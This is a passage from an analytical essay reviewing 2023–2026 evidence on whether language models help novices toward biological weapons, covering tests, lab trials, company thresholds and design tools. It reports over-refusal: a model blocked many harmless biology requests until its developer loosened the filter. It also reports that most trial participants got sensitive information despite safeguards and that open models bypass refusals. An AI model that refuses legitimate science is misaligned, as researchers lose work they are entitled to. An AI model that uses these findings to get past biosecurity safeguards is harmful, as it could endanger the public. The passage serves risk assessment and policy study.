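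Neither side had the evidence it needed. The bomber's case shows that a determined individual can succeed at demanding technical work, which counts against any claim that only a trained team could. But he worked with chemicals, and living organisms behave far less predictably. He is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up are harder to count. Even if the models gave accurate guidance in the conversations, that doesn't show that a novice could carry it out.

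Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are better documented, and they make it hard to believe that good instructions are enough. But they come from large state programmes decades ago that aimed to produce weapons reliably and in quantity, and a small group might settle for much less. Staff in those programmes also had no adviser available at all hours to look at what had gone wrong and suggest a fix. An AI assistant that does this falls somewhere between a written protocol and an expert at the next bench, and the disagreement is largely about which it is closer to. History can't settle this, but laboratory trials with novices could. In December 2024, however, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reported no known study connecting the information people get from LLMs with the later steps of an attack.

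### Thin evidence and the making of policy

Governments acted without waiting for such trials. In October 2023 the White House ordered developers of the most advanced models to test for biological dangers, and set a lower computing-power threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* addresses the researchers and officials behind measures like these, and the media coverage that encouraged them. It describes the literature as young, often speculative and methodologically weak, and concludes that current LLMs and biological tools pose no immediate risk.

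Its criticisms of the studies are mostly fair. It counts four studies of access to information: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model, which reported "minor uplift" with few details. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on the last three. On biological tools, it notes that even AlphaFold's predicted structures have performed less well than experimentally determined ones in some drug-design work, and that the data needed to train better tools are expensive and often proprietary. It also questions the computing thresholds, because small models can match larger ones and a developer can change the share of biological data to keep a model from counting as "biological".

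If the studies are too small and too opaque to establish a danger, they are also too small to rule one out, so they don't support the reassuring conclusion. To show how high the barriers are, the same paper cites an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make such an agent. But one of its two sources for the number is Kevin Esvelt's testimony to the US Senate, in which he warned about how quickly such weapons could spread.

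Several people who worked on the paper were employed by Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language models and have an interest in lighter rules. OpenAI likewise had an interest in how its own model performed. These interests strengthen the case for testing by outsiders, though they are no reason to dismiss the paper or OpenAI's study.

The paper's recommendations are surprisingly close to CLTR's, since it calls for researchers to analyse the whole risk chain and concentrate on models built for biology. It also cites CLTR's 2024 work in suggesting that LLMs might help with laboratory troubleshooting, and notes that hardly anyone had tested this. Steph Batalis of CSET, whose 2023 explainer the paper cites, had likewise asked policymakers to consider biological risk both with and without AI, since much of it exists either way.

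The argument was sharpest over open models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can monitor a chatbot it runs and improve its safeguards, but it cannot recall an open model after release. If AI gives real help with biological weapons, that is a reason not to release the most capable models openly, though this would hurt the researchers and small firms that rely on open models. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, examined a well-regarded policy paper that gave biological weapons as one reason for keeping some highly capable models closed. The essay took the paper as a fair sample of the evidence and found that evidence too weak for how heavily the argument relied on it.

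Defenders of restrictions could concede the point about existing models and still worry about later ones, because a release is permanent and capabilities were improving quickly. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it rests on a forecast, and officials who rely on it should say so. The forecast had some support by late 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still rated the risk as limited because the model could not replace hands-on skill.

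In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) addressed how to estimate risk from test scores, a problem all these studies had left open, and thanked both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent for their help. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had taken a middle position in 2024. It judged the effect of AI to be small for the time being but named capabilities that should change that judgement if they arrived, including models that can give sound instructions for advanced laboratory work and automated laboratories that reduce the need for skilled workers.

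## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changed

Within months, AI models could give sound advice on advanced laboratory work, one of the capabilities CNAS had said should change its judgement. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also stopped relying on written plans. They tested what models know about laboratory problems, then put beginners in real laboratories with and without AI. The models did extremely well on the tests. AI helped the beginners modestly at best, though the models they used are now more than a year old.

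### Tests of laboratory knowledge

In early 2025 SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. A typical question describes what someone did, often with a photograph, and asks which of several statements about the problem are true. Partly correct answers earn no credit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists, who answered only questions in their own areas of expertise, averaged 22.1%, while the best model scored 43.8%. Richard Moulange, who manages CLTR's policy work on AI and biosecurity, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that even teams of experts reached only about 40%.

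Moulange thinks this disproves the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier. It does disprove at least the strong version, since textbooks leave out the know-how needed to work out why an experiment failed. Moulange accepts that the evidence doesn't cover manual skill, because no written test can measure it.

A test score also does not measure uplift, because the test does not compare people with and without AI. Experts wrote the questions and included the relevant details in the right vocabulary. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer, and still has to carry out the right one. Developers now acknowledge this limit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with a model that scored near the top, describes the test as measuring relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".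 Beam attempted only 107 of the 279 questions, those that need no image.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did make the comparison, for work that can be done on a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not making full use of the models' abilities.

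Ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions, and another 47 did the programming tasks. These samples are small for such a precise figure, but the effect is far larger than any in the planning studies of 2023 and 2024 and is unlikely to be due to chance.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of attack planning led by Amazon, however, found no "material" uplift in biology. The study recruited 527 people with limited training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and about 140 of them worked on biology. Some had an unreleased model and others only a search engine, and the experts who graded the plans did not know which. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

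A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one, so a real but smaller benefit would not have qualified. The result also fits with the one from Zhang and colleagues better than it first appears to, because a model can answer separate questions well without enabling a novice to assemble a whole plan that experts find convincing.

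### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common, harmless procedure lasting about three days. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate.

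The observations are more useful than the score. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version used in the pilot seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus more on how AI helps or hinders people and less on statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but a government deciding how much to worry also needs to know the size of the effect.

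*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of uplift so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that modelled parts of laboratory work with viruses, and they received goals but no instructions. Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

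The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the rate with an LLM could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

The interval is so wide because hardly any participants completed the work. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is fairly clear evidence that most beginners fail at this work within eight weeks, with or without AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI improves their chances.

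The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059, just short of significance). The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, though leaving out the dropouts makes the two groups less comparable. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. In a combined analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

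The best guess is that these models gave these participants a small benefit, and a very large one is unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, probably because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text cannot. Over the weeks, participants with LLMs came to think less of them, while participants without them became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

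More than half of the participants who had only the internet taught themselves to grow cells, a skill thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge learned from a mentor. That result is awkward for skeptics whatever AI adds. But in some ways the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

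### Older results and newer models

The participants mostly used models released in the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them would improve.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went through the LLM group's conversations and notebooks for one task to see why the novices had failed. The task began with a choice of materials that could be worked out entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who reached this point had chosen correctly, but many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. On the new count, only 29 started their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29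 but only 21% of the 56.

Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better. This is good evidence that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but not that the uplift would be large. The 29 may have been the more able participants anyway, and 17 of them still failed even though they had the right plan.

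The low success rates in the laboratory probably still hold in late 2026, because better models have not improved beginners' manual skills. The estimate of how much AI adds is probably now too low. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as yet to be done. In tests without human participants, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

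### What the companies decided

AI companies could not wait for better trials, because they had models to release. Several have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training (*System card*, 2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models in internal tests, according to a press report copied by Longterm Wiki. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July by treating ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

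Neither decision was a finding of uplift. "We cannot rule it out" is a statement about the evidence, and a company with weaker tests can rule out less. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute examined seven companies and credited only Anthropic with any such trial. A study that small could miss a large effect, so adding safeguards was reasonable. The safeguards are not proof that the model was dangerous, though people on the worried side of the debate sometimes cite them as such.

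By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in September it did the same with Claude Opus 5.5.

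Anthropic's language about its strongest models has become firmer. In September it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have the lower-threshold capabilities, rather than that it could not rule them out. It placed the model below the higher threshold "with some uncertainty". Both are still the developer's own judgements. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for the second judgement, found that it depended mostly on exercises in which people tried to get useful help from the model and the model fell short as an expert adviser. Such exercises are slow and expensive to repeat for every release, and their results depend on the testers' skill.

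Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the company's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. This is a serious problem for any threshold, because a company designs its tests around the dangers it can already imagine and may learn that a model has gone well past them only after people have started using it.

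Precaution also hinders legitimate science. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August 2026, because so many of them had been harmless. Virology and toxicology remained off limits. Anthropic now sells its strongest model as Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to anyone, and as Mythos 5.2, which biomedical organisations can apply to use (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This spares some researchers the obstruction, but it works only if the company can tell a legitimate applicant from a dangerous one.

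### Biological tools

None of these arrangements covers the specialised tools that Nelson and Rose had emphasised. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study commissioned by the Department of Defense. Its expert committee concluded that existing or near-term tools could help design molecules, including toxins, but could not yet design a new virus or make a known pathogen more harmful. The data needed to train tools that could do so were not known to exist. According to Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, the committee also concluded more broadly that even advanced tools may not make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical product.

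Part of this assessment was soon outdated. Six months later, scientists reported using a biological tool to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. Moulange called this "a step change". These viruses are harmless to people, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that was shown to work. The committee's point about the physical world also still held, since trained scientists had to build and test the designs.

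A biological tool that only experts can operate is less worrying than one that an LLM can operate for anyone. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven LLM agents could choose and operate such tools in the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but scores fell to between roughly 30% and 70% when they had to choose one for a realistic project. The agents could often operate the two tools they were given, but few did so reliably, and a single data-handling error frequently ruined an attempt.

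Lee and colleagues think some features of their tests led them to underestimate the risk. Each agent worked from a single prompt, with nobody to correct small errors, and the leading commercial models often refused. But the tests covered only basic operation, and nobody made any of the resulting designs to see whether they worked. More biological detail in the prompt did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to guess what to tell an agent. The agents have begun to lower the expertise barrier, but the RAND results do not show that a novice could get a working design from them.

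Refusals are also a weak defence here, because openly available models did about as well as commercial ones on the simpler of the design tasks. Many of the tools are open too. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools that found 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### Expert judgement in late 2026

Moulange believes that much of the debate has focused on the wrong people. Complete novices tend to fail even with good advice, and the most capable state programmes can already do terrible things without AI. In Moulange's view, the people in between gain the most from AI, such as a scientist with a doctorate in a neighbouring field. CLTR made the same argument in 2024. Moulange suspects that companies built their thresholds around novices partly because undergraduates are cheaper to recruit for a study.

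The evidence for this is suggestive. According to Moulange, Anthropic's trials found that people with advanced training got no clear benefit from a model of early 2025, some from Opus 4, and enough from Opus 4.5 at the end of that year to bring the result close to a danger level set in advance. Moulange concedes that the groups were small, and the trials tested only planning. If the view is right, the trial by Hong and colleagues studied the group likely to gain least, so its weak result offers no reassurance about trained biologists. Only a laboratory trial with trained biologists would show whether they gain more.

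There is some evidence that skilled people seek this kind of help. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). One may have had links to a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts. The cases do not establish how much Claude contributed, or whether anyone intended to build a weapon.

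Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and cited a similar estimate from a panel of specialists. That is very high for a catastrophe on this scale, and Moulange thinks it could rise a lot within a few years, especially if AI systems begin to do laboratory work themselves. No such pandemic has ever happened, so the estimate reflects how worried informed people are and does not establish the size of the risk.

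The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads and Moulange contributes to, is more guarded. Its 2026 edition notes that several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices, and that it remains hard to judge how far practical obstacles hold people back. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", which Gupta and colleagues cite too. Governments that act early may impose pointless restrictions, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

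Others remain unconvinced that much has changed. Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist, argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI speeds up access to knowledge but that the physical work "will remain necessary for the foreseeable future". *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. But *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not count on attackers lacking them. Jetelina is right that the work remains, but novices taught themselves to grow cells in a few weeks, which suggests that some of it is easier to learn than skeptics had assumed.
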